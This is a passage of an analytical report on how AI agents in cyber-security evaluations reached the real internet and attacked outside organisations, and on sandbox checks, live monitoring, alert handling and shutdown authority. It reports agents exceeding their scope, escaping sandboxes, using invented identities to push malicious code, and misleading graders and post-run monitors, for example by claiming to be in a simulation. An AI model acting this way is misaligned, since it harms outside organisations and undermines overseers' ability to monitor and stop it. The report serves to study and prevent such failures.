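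Anthropic wants this probing to be lengthy, because a later evaluation may involve thousands of runs and one of them may expose something a short test missed. That will be hard to fit into current schedules. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an assessment, which generally involves thousands of simulations. If developers want thorough probing, they will have to allow more time or let evaluators do it on an older model before the new one arrives.

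Evaluators must also confirm that each task is solvable. In the Opus 4.7 incident, Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target before it turned to the real company with the same name. A working target might have kept it inside the exercise. But a check at the start would have missed the fault in the research model's run, where the practice target shut down after 24 hours. The runs in the four incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so long tasks need repeated checks that the target is still available.

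The requirement to state scope as an instruction would have removed the false claim about the network. It would probably have helped Opus 4.7 most, since that model responded well to clear signs that it lacked permission. Irregular says the instructions for this exercise already gave the target's internal addresses. Anthropic says no prompt limited where Claude could search. Both can be right, because giving an agent its target's addresses doesn't forbid it to look elsewhere.

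The last requirement is a live monitor that knows the scope of the exercise and watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic replayed the incidents and found that its new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. This is encouraging, but Anthropic built the monitors after seeing these cases. Ordinary security software may be less useful. Irregular says most existing tools flag many of the legitimate attacks in a hacking test, so reviewers would have to find the few real problems among many false alarms.

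### Four developers and one evaluator

Irregular's tests affected at least four developers. OpenAI disclosed a case on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Meta confirmed one the same week, and Google followed in September.

Meta confirmed that a mistake by its evaluator gave its model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and that the model exploited a weakness at a company Meta did not name. The trade publication ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta had not confirmed a press report that the model altered the company's internal systems.

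Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the vendor, Irregular, later confirmed that all four developers' cases involved the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July. Anthropic had notified Irregular on 27 July, so Anthropic's review probably led Irregular to warn the other three. The public found out in stages between 30 July and 18 September.

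Constantin argues that four companies losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment points to a problem with managing suppliers. This usefully corrects the impression that models were breaking out everywhere, but it explains only how the models reached the internet. It doesn't explain why some of them continued after recognising that a target was real, which Anthropic now treats as partly an alignment problem.

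In its account, published on 14 August, Irregular says that the issue began in a single evaluation scenario and that later disclosures were "not materially separate incidents". This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Irregular's description fits the exercise with the unlucky company name, which is also the one its post discusses in detail.

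The post doesn't say how many times models attacked real systems. It gives a rate of fewer than one in 10,000 simulations but no total, so there could be up to nine cases in 100,000 simulations or up to 99 in a million. A week earlier, Irregular had declined to say whether other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reported that Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused the company of making several compromises sound like one.

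Developers use outside evaluators partly so that they aren't the only judges of their own products. But few companies do this work, and Irregular, one of them, has only about 35 employees, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, a Romanian news report. When several developers rely on one small company, its mistakes can cause failures at all of them. OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will continue to work with Irregular. Switching evaluators would not remove this risk if the developers all moved to the same replacement.

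### When internet access is deliberate

In July the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem, with agents it had intentionally connected to the internet so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure what the models could do. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

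Mythos 5 overstepped its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%), taking 17 of these actions. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI counted none in the other five models' 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. The 21% therefore shouldn't be treated as a general rate for Mythos 5.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval. The project's maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

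A test for open connections wouldn't have stopped these runs, because the network was working as AISI intended. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and says it didn't revisit this decision quickly enough as models improved. With a record of assumptions like the booking company's, AISI would have caught this if each new model automatically triggered a review.

Other preparations were also incomplete. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within its scope, although agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. The law firm Pinsent Masons highlights AISI's statement that it had not "explicitly told" the agents what they were prohibited from doing online. AISI's hacking tests also had weaker network limits than its other evaluations, all of which already used detailed network controls.

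AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had begun on 25 July. AISI is now adding live monitoring of evaluations and will require a specific reason for any internet access.

The table compares how Anthropic's checks might have performed in these cases and in OpenAI's July breach. The entries are judgements, because nobody has rerun the incidents with each check added separately.

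| Check | Claude at Irregular | AISI's July runs | OpenAI's July breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation | Very likely to prevent all four incidents | No help, because AISI wanted internet access | Probably not enough, because the flaw was unknown |
| Have the model probe the sandbox | Likely to find the open connection | Little help, because agents didn't try to break out | Might have found the flaw, given enough time |
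| Confirm that tasks can be solved | Likely to help in some runs | Likely to help in some runs | Likely to leave fewer agents looking for another route |
| State scope as an instruction | Most useful for Opus 4.7 | Could have helped, because no online limits existed | Uncertain |
| Monitor live | Likely to stop the runs | Likely to raise the alarm sooner | Likely to raise an alert before the breach, by OpenAI's account |

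Live monitoring and solvable tasks would probably have helped in all three cases. Verifying isolation is the easiest and most reliable check, but it doesn't help when an evaluator gives the model internet access on purpose. Such an evaluator depends much more on scope, monitoring and the model's own restraint.

### Repeating the checks automatically

A successful test describes the environment at one moment. Suppose that engineers make 20 changes a week to the network and its services, and that one change in 500 accidentally opens a path to the internet. After 26 weeks and 520 changes, the chance that at least one has opened a path is:

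1 − (499/500)⁵²⁰ ≈ 65%

These numbers are made up, but they show how quickly an old result becomes unreliable even when engineers rarely make mistakes. The booking company gave its mirror test a review date of 15 January 2027. If the test passes that day and someone changes a network rule on the 16th, the team has no current evidence that the mirror is closed.

Teams should write each security invariant as an automatic test and run it repeatedly during the evaluation. If the test covers a newly opened path, running it every hour limits the time the path goes unnoticed to an hour, whereas running it only before each evaluation could leave the path open for the rest of a 34-hour run.

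| What must remain true | Test | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| No path leads from the sandbox to the internet | From a new sandbox, try to send a unique code to a server the security team owns, directly and through every available service; no code may arrive | Before each batch of runs, after any network change and every hour |
| One run can't leave messages for another | Leave a mark from one sandbox and look for it from a second | Before each batch and after any change to a shared service |
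| The agent has the tools its prompt promises | Install an approved package and push a harmless branch | Before each batch and every ten minutes |
| The prompt describes the environment correctly | Compare its statements with the latest test results | After any change to the prompt or the network |

The infrastructure team can run these tests, but the machine-learning team has to provide the prompt and the list of tools. The tests should be run from the same kind of sandbox, and with the same credentials, that the agent will use. A test run from an engineer's laptop may be subject to different network rules and give a misleading result.

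The tests also need checking. If the program that sends the code is broken, no code arrives and the sandbox appears to be sealed. The security team can check for this by opening a connection in a spare environment and confirming that the test reports it. If any test fails or doesn't run, no new agents should start until someone has found out why.

Automatic tests cover only the routes that someone has thought of, so they can't replace supervised attempts to escape. When a model finds a new route during one of these attempts, the team closes it and adds a test that will show if a later change reopens it.

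A new model should also trigger another round of checks, even if it seems better behaved. In November, Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox. The models could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

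That is a large improvement, but 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still about 56. Compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, also more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. Neither result is a reason to test the sandbox less often.

### What a contract can transfer

A contract with an evaluator can specify who tests the network, who confirms that the tasks work and who watches the runs. It can require the evaluator to send the test results before the developer allows access to the model, and set a deadline for reporting an incident. It can also specify who pays if something goes wrong.

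An evaluator's promise to cover losses is worth only what it or its insurer can pay, which limits the promise's value when the evaluator is much smaller than its customers. Irregular has raised about $80 million in total. The organisations that Claude attacked hadn't signed the contract between Anthropic and Irregular, so it couldn't take away any claims they had against either company. Martin reported in August that significant questions about legal liability and disclosure remained unanswered.

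Knowledge of the model is even harder to transfer. An evaluator may have an unreleased model for only a few days, while the developer has months of training records. Anthropic's practices mostly list what evaluators must do. A fair agreement would also require the developer to disclose what it knows about the model's persistence, any earlier escape attempts and the safeguards it has removed. The developer may still not know enough, since Anthropic's own pre-release testing had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave.

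Two companies can sign off on a setting and still understand it differently. Irregular plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers. For a sealed test, the most useful page would show the prompt's exact statements about the environment next to the latest network test results, with a named person from each company approving both. This would take perhaps an hour per evaluation and would have shown two people the contradiction.

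The contract should also specify what the evaluator may tell others. Irregular says it timed its August account to follow public comments from all the relevant customers, although Google's case did not become public until September. Customers need time to investigate, but a flaw in a shared environment can put another customer's tests at risk the same day. The evaluator should be free to warn other customers immediately, without naming whose model exposed the problem. Irregular suggests agreeing beforehand on how to share evidence such as transcripts, which would avoid negotiating confidentiality during an incident.

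Anthropic writes that it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is probably the right working rule for the developer. It chose to run the model without its usual safeguards, and it can withhold the model until it has seen the test results. It needs to use that power carefully, though, because an evaluator that depends on a developer for access may be reluctant to publish embarrassing findings.

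### Outside review and common standards

METR has agreed to investigate the four Anthropic incidents under an initial eight-week agreement that can be extended. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information. These terms are broader than those OpenAI set for the Hugging Face investigation, and could let METR ask employees what each person involved believed about the network. METR did not appear to have published its findings by late November 2026.

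Two other METR publications are easy to confuse with that investigation. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. METR's November report on how quickly Anthropic develops AI is also separate from its work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* AISI planned to have METR review AISI's July runs but was still settling the scope when it published its report.

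According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigations to establish which models were involved, what the conditions were, and which safeguards were active. With saved results from automatic tests, investigators could answer part of this immediately. It's still unclear when the internet connection at Irregular first opened, but the January incident shows some tests had internet access more than six months before anyone noticed.

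The industry doesn't yet seem to have a common standard for evaluation environments. Anthropic has its list for partners, AISI has guidelines for sandboxes, and Irregular has promised a white paper on best practice. Anthropic and AISI agree on a good deal, including live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved. Both also now treat internet access as needing a specific justification.

Irregular's concern about realism is the main obstacle to going further. A sealed test may underestimate what a model could do for an attacker with an ordinary internet connection, and a developer might then release the model with safeguards that are too weak. But not all of an assessment's several thousand simulations need internet access. Evaluators could seal most of them and connect a few dozen, with a person watching each connected run. They would learn less about rare behaviour on the open internet,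 which is also the behaviour most likely to harm someone outside the test.

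## Who watches the agents and who can stop them

A person watching a connected test needs to know which signs of trouble to look for and what they are allowed to do about them. So do the on-call staff who get alerts at night from thousands of unwatched runs. An alert will only get a run stopped if it reaches someone who understands it and has the authority to act.

### Three signals from one agent

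Suppose the booking company's agent is fixing a bug at two in the morning and needs a package that the mirror doesn't have. The company wanted the agent to get a clear message and stop, but a recent change has broken the message.

At 02:10 the mirror slows down because the agent has requested the package hundreds of times. The slowdown is an infrastructure signal, like a crash or an outage. The infrastructure engineer on call sees a busy server, adds capacity and goes back to bed, because agents use machines unevenly and faulty jobs often repeat requests.

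At 02:25 a security tool reports that the agent's credential was used to request a list of accounts from the build server. Unusual identity calls like this are security signals, as are port sweeps. The analyst on call traces the request to an approved agent run. Engineers' scripts often make odd requests, and because the run was approved, no further investigation seems necessary.

At 02:31, monitoring software flags a sentence in the agent's reasoning about whether another account could fetch the package. Model signals like this come from what a model writes and how it uses its tools. The machine-learning engineer has seen many such sentences, because models consider far more options than they pursue. OpenAI writes that finding hidden efficiencies can be desired behaviour, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

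Each reading is reasonable, but someone with all three signals would see an agent that can't finish its task, has thought about using another account and has started looking for one.

The company can send all three kinds of alert to one queue and label each with the run, its owner, the model and the systems the run may use. If two kinds of alert come from the same run within an hour, the queue should page someone from each team. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), a report by the security advisory firm IANS, also recommends comparing activity across runs, since repeated probing or shared credentials may look suspicious only when viewed together. All of this requires each run to have its own credential.

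The person who reviews an alert can still misjudge it. After the September incident, OpenAI found other cases in which agents had reached outside services through the domain name service, and its monitoring had rated some of them as less severe than it should have. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, some alerts were also misread because an agent's failure to get the information it was looking for was taken as a sign that it had failed to get out, although its requests had already left the sandbox. The booking company's staff should first check whether anything crossed a boundary, regardless of what the agent gained.

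### OpenAI's revised procedure

In a blog post published with its technical report, OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the Hugging Face breach. The post says that some early signals "should" have led to an earlier response, while the report says only that they "could" have.

In the new procedure, classifiers first check a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If they find a concern, the system notifies security and research staff, with a target of doing so within 30 minutes.

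At OpenAI, the most serious alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and those staff have the authority to end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a run with a grave alert stops unless someone can show that it is safe to continue.

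On 19 July, agents read the stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. Pausing the right runs within 30 minutes would have prevented this. However, the alert came from a security tool, and OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule only for its model monitors.

Much of the procedure was unfinished when OpenAI published it.

| Part of the procedure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitor all training by reinforcement learning and all evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Required |
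| Monitor every workload in which a model has tools | A goal, with coverage growing |
| Notify security and research staff | In force, with a 30-minute target |
| Page staff round the clock for the gravest alerts | In force |
| Pause unless the alert is shown to be false within 30 minutes | In force, as an expectation |
| Stop an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page | In development |
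| Halt all evaluations of one type, or all those using one kind of agent | In development |
| Set severity levels, with a response for each | In development |
| Specify which teams must take part | Planned |
| Settle who may pause, isolate, notify and restore | Planned |
| Shut down severe cases with no human involved | Long-term aim |

The planned severity levels would cover attempts to bypass a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another organisation's security controls. The team that noticed the message board in late May saw examples of the first two, so this list would have given it a clear reason to report them.

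A more serious gap is that OpenAI has not named one person to decide whether to pause the activity. It pages three teams and expects "those teams" to pause it, but each could wait for another to act, as with any overlapping duty.

The incident of 20 September tested the procedure. Detection was quick, with an alert in about 15 minutes and a human reviewer three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours. If this was one of the most serious alerts, the pause came about two hours late. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) calls this a failure of the "kill switch". The staff's confusion about whether the run should have stopped by itself may have mattered as much, because people who expect a run to stop automatically have less reason to stop it themselves.

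### The claim about July

OpenAI claims its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but so far this is only the company's own judgement in hindsight.

A day would have been enough time, since even on 19 July, when the response was slow, staff began stopping runs within six hours of the alert. The September alert also makes the claim more plausible, because that incident was new to the monitors.

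But OpenAI writes that during its investigation it made its monitor better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the current monitors include those improvements, the replay tested them on behaviour their developers had already studied. The agents were also easier to catch than a model that wrote less about its plans would be, because they wrote openly about what they were doing even when they were trying to deceive the automated graders.

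OpenAI hasn't said how many false alarms the same monitors would have raised that week. A monitor that flagged every hacking test would also have paged the security team before the breach, and staff would soon have learned to ignore it. A fairer test would mix the July records with records from ordinary weeks and give the alerts to responders who don't know which are which. It would then measure how many alerts from each set lead to a pause.

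### What Anthropic's replays found

Anthropic has published more detail about its own replays, in which it ran three existing safeguards on the records of the first three incidents at Irregular. Two of them, the classifiers and the check on each action, come from Anthropic's products. The third reviews transcripts after a run.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
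| Classifiers that block hacking | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns | Flag over 40% of turns |
| Check on each action before it runs | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 55% of actions | Denies 7% of actions |
| Review after the run | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack | Flags the incident, but depends on what the model wrote |

The classifiers look best here because they flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, and a single flag is enough to end a session. But they are unsuitable for legitimate hacking tests because they would end those too.

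An agent's behavior after a denial also matters. In a few reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company, while Mythos 5 often tried again and was denied again. Anthropic's coding product shows the user a question after three denials in a row. An evaluation running overnight has no user to ask, so repeated denials should end the run or page someone.

Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation misled the review after the run. The review did catch the internal research model's incident, but only through the model's written reasoning. Anthropic thinks it would probably have missed that incident if the model hadn't noticed and described the harm it had caused.

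So neither reading the reasoning nor ignoring it is safe. A team could run the review with and without the reasoning and investigate if either version raises a flag, but this would use more computing and produce more false alarms. Anthropic has added another classifier to its internal monitoring, with instructions aimed at incidents like these, and plans to make the review harder to mislead.

### The cost of false alarms

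Serious events are rare, so even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose an organisation runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and one run in 23,500 is a real event. Its monitor detects 90% of real events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless runs. Each day it raises:

- Real alerts: 100,000 × (1/23,500) × 0.9 ≈ 3.8
- False alerts: 100,000 × (1 − 1/23,500) × 0.001 ≈ 100

That makes about 104 alerts a day, fewer than four of them real. If each takes half an hour to check, that is about 52 hours of work a day, so two or three people have to be on duty at all times. The rate of one in 23,500 comes from Anthropic's hacking tests at Irregular, and ordinary work probably produces fewer real events. The other figures are made up for illustration.

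On these numbers, a responder sees about 26 false alarms for every real one and may come to expect the next alert to be false. That might help explain why reviewers dismiss correct warnings.

Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 14 alerts a day and seven hours of review, and more than a quarter of the alerts would be real. Raising detection from 90% to 99% would hardly change the workload, but would catch one more real event every two or three days. Adjusting the same monitor to improve one rate usually makes the other worse. OpenAI tries to avoid this trade-off by having automated investigators examine what the first classifiers flag before it reaches a person.

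Combining signals from different teams can also help. Suppose half of the real alerts come with an infrastructure or security signal from the same run, but only 1% of the false ones do. About three alerts a day would have a second signal, and two of them would be real. Responders should open these first, but they can't ignore the rest, which include the other half of the real alerts.

This calculation assumes that the signals fail independently. If an agent's explanation persuades both the model monitor and the analyst reading the security alert, the second signal adds much less.

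### Who should be able to stop a run

Pausing a whole training run costs more than ending one attempt at a task within it. A run can include a very large number of these attempts. Ending one wastes a little computing, but pausing the run leaves every processor idle. If a run uses 10,000 processors at an assumed price of $2 an hour each, a one-hour pause costs $20,000, plus the cost of redoing any work lost since the model was last saved. Ten needless pauses of that length in a day would cost $200,000 and delay the run by ten hours.

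Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *C* the cost of stopping and *H* the harm that stopping would prevent. Stopping is worthwhile on average when:

*pH* > *C*

With the false-alarm figures above, *p* is about 0.037, so the harm has to be at least 27 times the cost to justify intervening. For the one-hour pause, that threshold is about $540,000, and a break-in at another company could easily do more damage. If ending a single attempt costs $5, the threshold is only $135, so there is little reason to hesitate. But ending one attempt may prevent very little if other agents already have what it found, as they did in July.

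The run's owner is well placed to decide whether to stop it, because the owner knows what the task requires, can often recognise a harmless oddity and knows how to stop without losing work. But the owner also wants the results and may be asleep. An owner who has already explained away ten strange alerts is also likely to explain away the next one.

Security staff have no stake in the results, are used to acting on incomplete evidence, and can see whether the same behavior is occurring in other runs. But they may not know what the model is supposed to do, especially in a hacking test. They may also hesitate to halt a training run that took months to prepare, particularly if a mistake would damage their standing with the research team.

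Letting any responder stop a run saves the time it takes to find the right person. In July, UK AISI staff ended all their runs within an hour of an alert, though those were evaluations, which are cheaper to stop than a large training run. But a junior engineer may be afraid to stop a run at three in the morning. The company has to promise in writing not to punish anyone for a pause made in good faith, and keep that promise the first time a false alarm loses it a day of training.

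An automatic rule acts within seconds, whereas a person might hesitate out of worry for their career. Anthropic uses a classifier in its evaluation environments that blocks an attempted escape before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company had to modify the version it uses in training so that the model wouldn't learn to avoid detection. One bad update to an automatic rule could also end thousands of harmless tasks before anyone noticed.

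It seems best to have an automatic rule for single attempts and to let any paged responder pause the whole run. The owner should be able to object, but not to delay the pause. For training problems that don't threaten anyone outside, OpenAI plans thresholds for deciding whether a problem calls for immediate containment, changes during the run, or changes before the next one. This would avoid halting a long run over every instance of cheating.

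The booking company could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who may take it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| End one attempt | The automatic rule, or anyone on call | Immediately |
| Pause every agent using the same service | Anyone on call, without asking the owner | 30 minutes after the page, unless someone has shown that the alert is false |
| Cut off the mirror or build server | The infrastructure engineer on call, or security if there is no answer | 15 minutes after a request |
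| Tell an affected outsider | The head of security | One day after confirming that an agent reached the outsider's systems |
| Restart | All three teams, with a manager who doesn't depend on the run | None |

Telling outsiders needs its own deadline because it is easy to put off once the danger seems to have passed. Mediafax reports that OpenAI identified the access to the Australian government portal on 11 August. Of the 84 days before the government heard, the company took 54 to notice the access and another 30 to tell anyone affected. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first delay, because the second depended on when OpenAI decided to tell them. OpenAI has since notified dozens of other organisations about agents that got round controls or had other unwanted effects on their systems, and expects its review to take months.

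### Practising together

IANS advises companies to update their response exercises to cover agents that pursue legitimate goals in unintended ways. Traditional exercises usually feature an intruder, so participants look for someone to lock out, but the problem may instead be an agent running a colleague's approved job. IANS doesn't describe an exercise of this kind, and no laboratory appears to have published results from one.

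The booking company could begin with the 2 a.m. scenario, in which the run's owner is unavailable and the alert doesn't make clear whether the agent succeeded. The organiser gives each team only its own signal and measures how long the teams take to connect all three. The organiser should also include some harmless alerts, because a team that expects every exercise to end in a pause will learn to pause the agent without thinking.

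The September incident shows why a written procedure isn't enough, so after the discussion the teams should stop a real run that contains nothing valuable. They need to confirm that the agents have stopped, that no scheduler has started new ones and that the logs still exist.

One successful test is weak evidence that a stop mechanism is reliable. A mechanism that fails one time in ten will still pass a single test 90% of the time, and the company would need 29 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95). The infrastructure team can automate these tests and run one every night. The full exercise with people might take place every three months and before the company adopts a new model.

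### Restarting

Resuming too early can undo the benefit of stopping. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

Jake Williams, a security specialist who advises IANS's clients, calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI didn't add monitoring once it knew agents were exploiting the package server. He writes that the security team "very clearly knew", but he overlooks how little of that knowledge had reached the people leading the July response. He is still right that OpenAI should have added monitoring, because agents are most likely to retry a service they have just broken into.

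A restart should therefore depend on more than a repair. The booking company could require the following:

| Condition | Who confirms it |
|---|---|
| The boundary that failed passes its automatic test | Infrastructure |
| The teams know why the agent tried to cross it, or have written down that they don't | Machine learning |
| No model that trained while the route was open runs without extra limits | Machine learning |
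| The monitors raise an alert when someone replays the recorded activity | Security |
| Someone has successfully stopped a run of this type | Security |

OpenAI's restart on 7 July would have failed at least the third and fourth conditions. After the breach, OpenAI was stricter. It approved workloads case by case, with requirements for each one's environment, network access, prompts, monitoring and review, and didn't automatically clear hacking evaluations that seemed less risky. Anthropic similarly required its repaired training environments to pass a new certification before it used them in another run.

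Explaining why an agent misbehaved is the slowest part. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions by May 2026. It wants investigators to ask whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address the root causes. According to The Decoder, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

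Few organisations will keep everything switched off for that long. They can restart on a smaller scale while the investigation continues, as OpenAI did when it carried out smaller training runs and evaluations before its largest planned run. The booking company might allow ten agents instead of hundreds, give each its own copy of the mirror and have an engineer watch them during working hours. If the machine-learning team still can't explain the behaviour after a month, the company should keep those limits or switch to another model.
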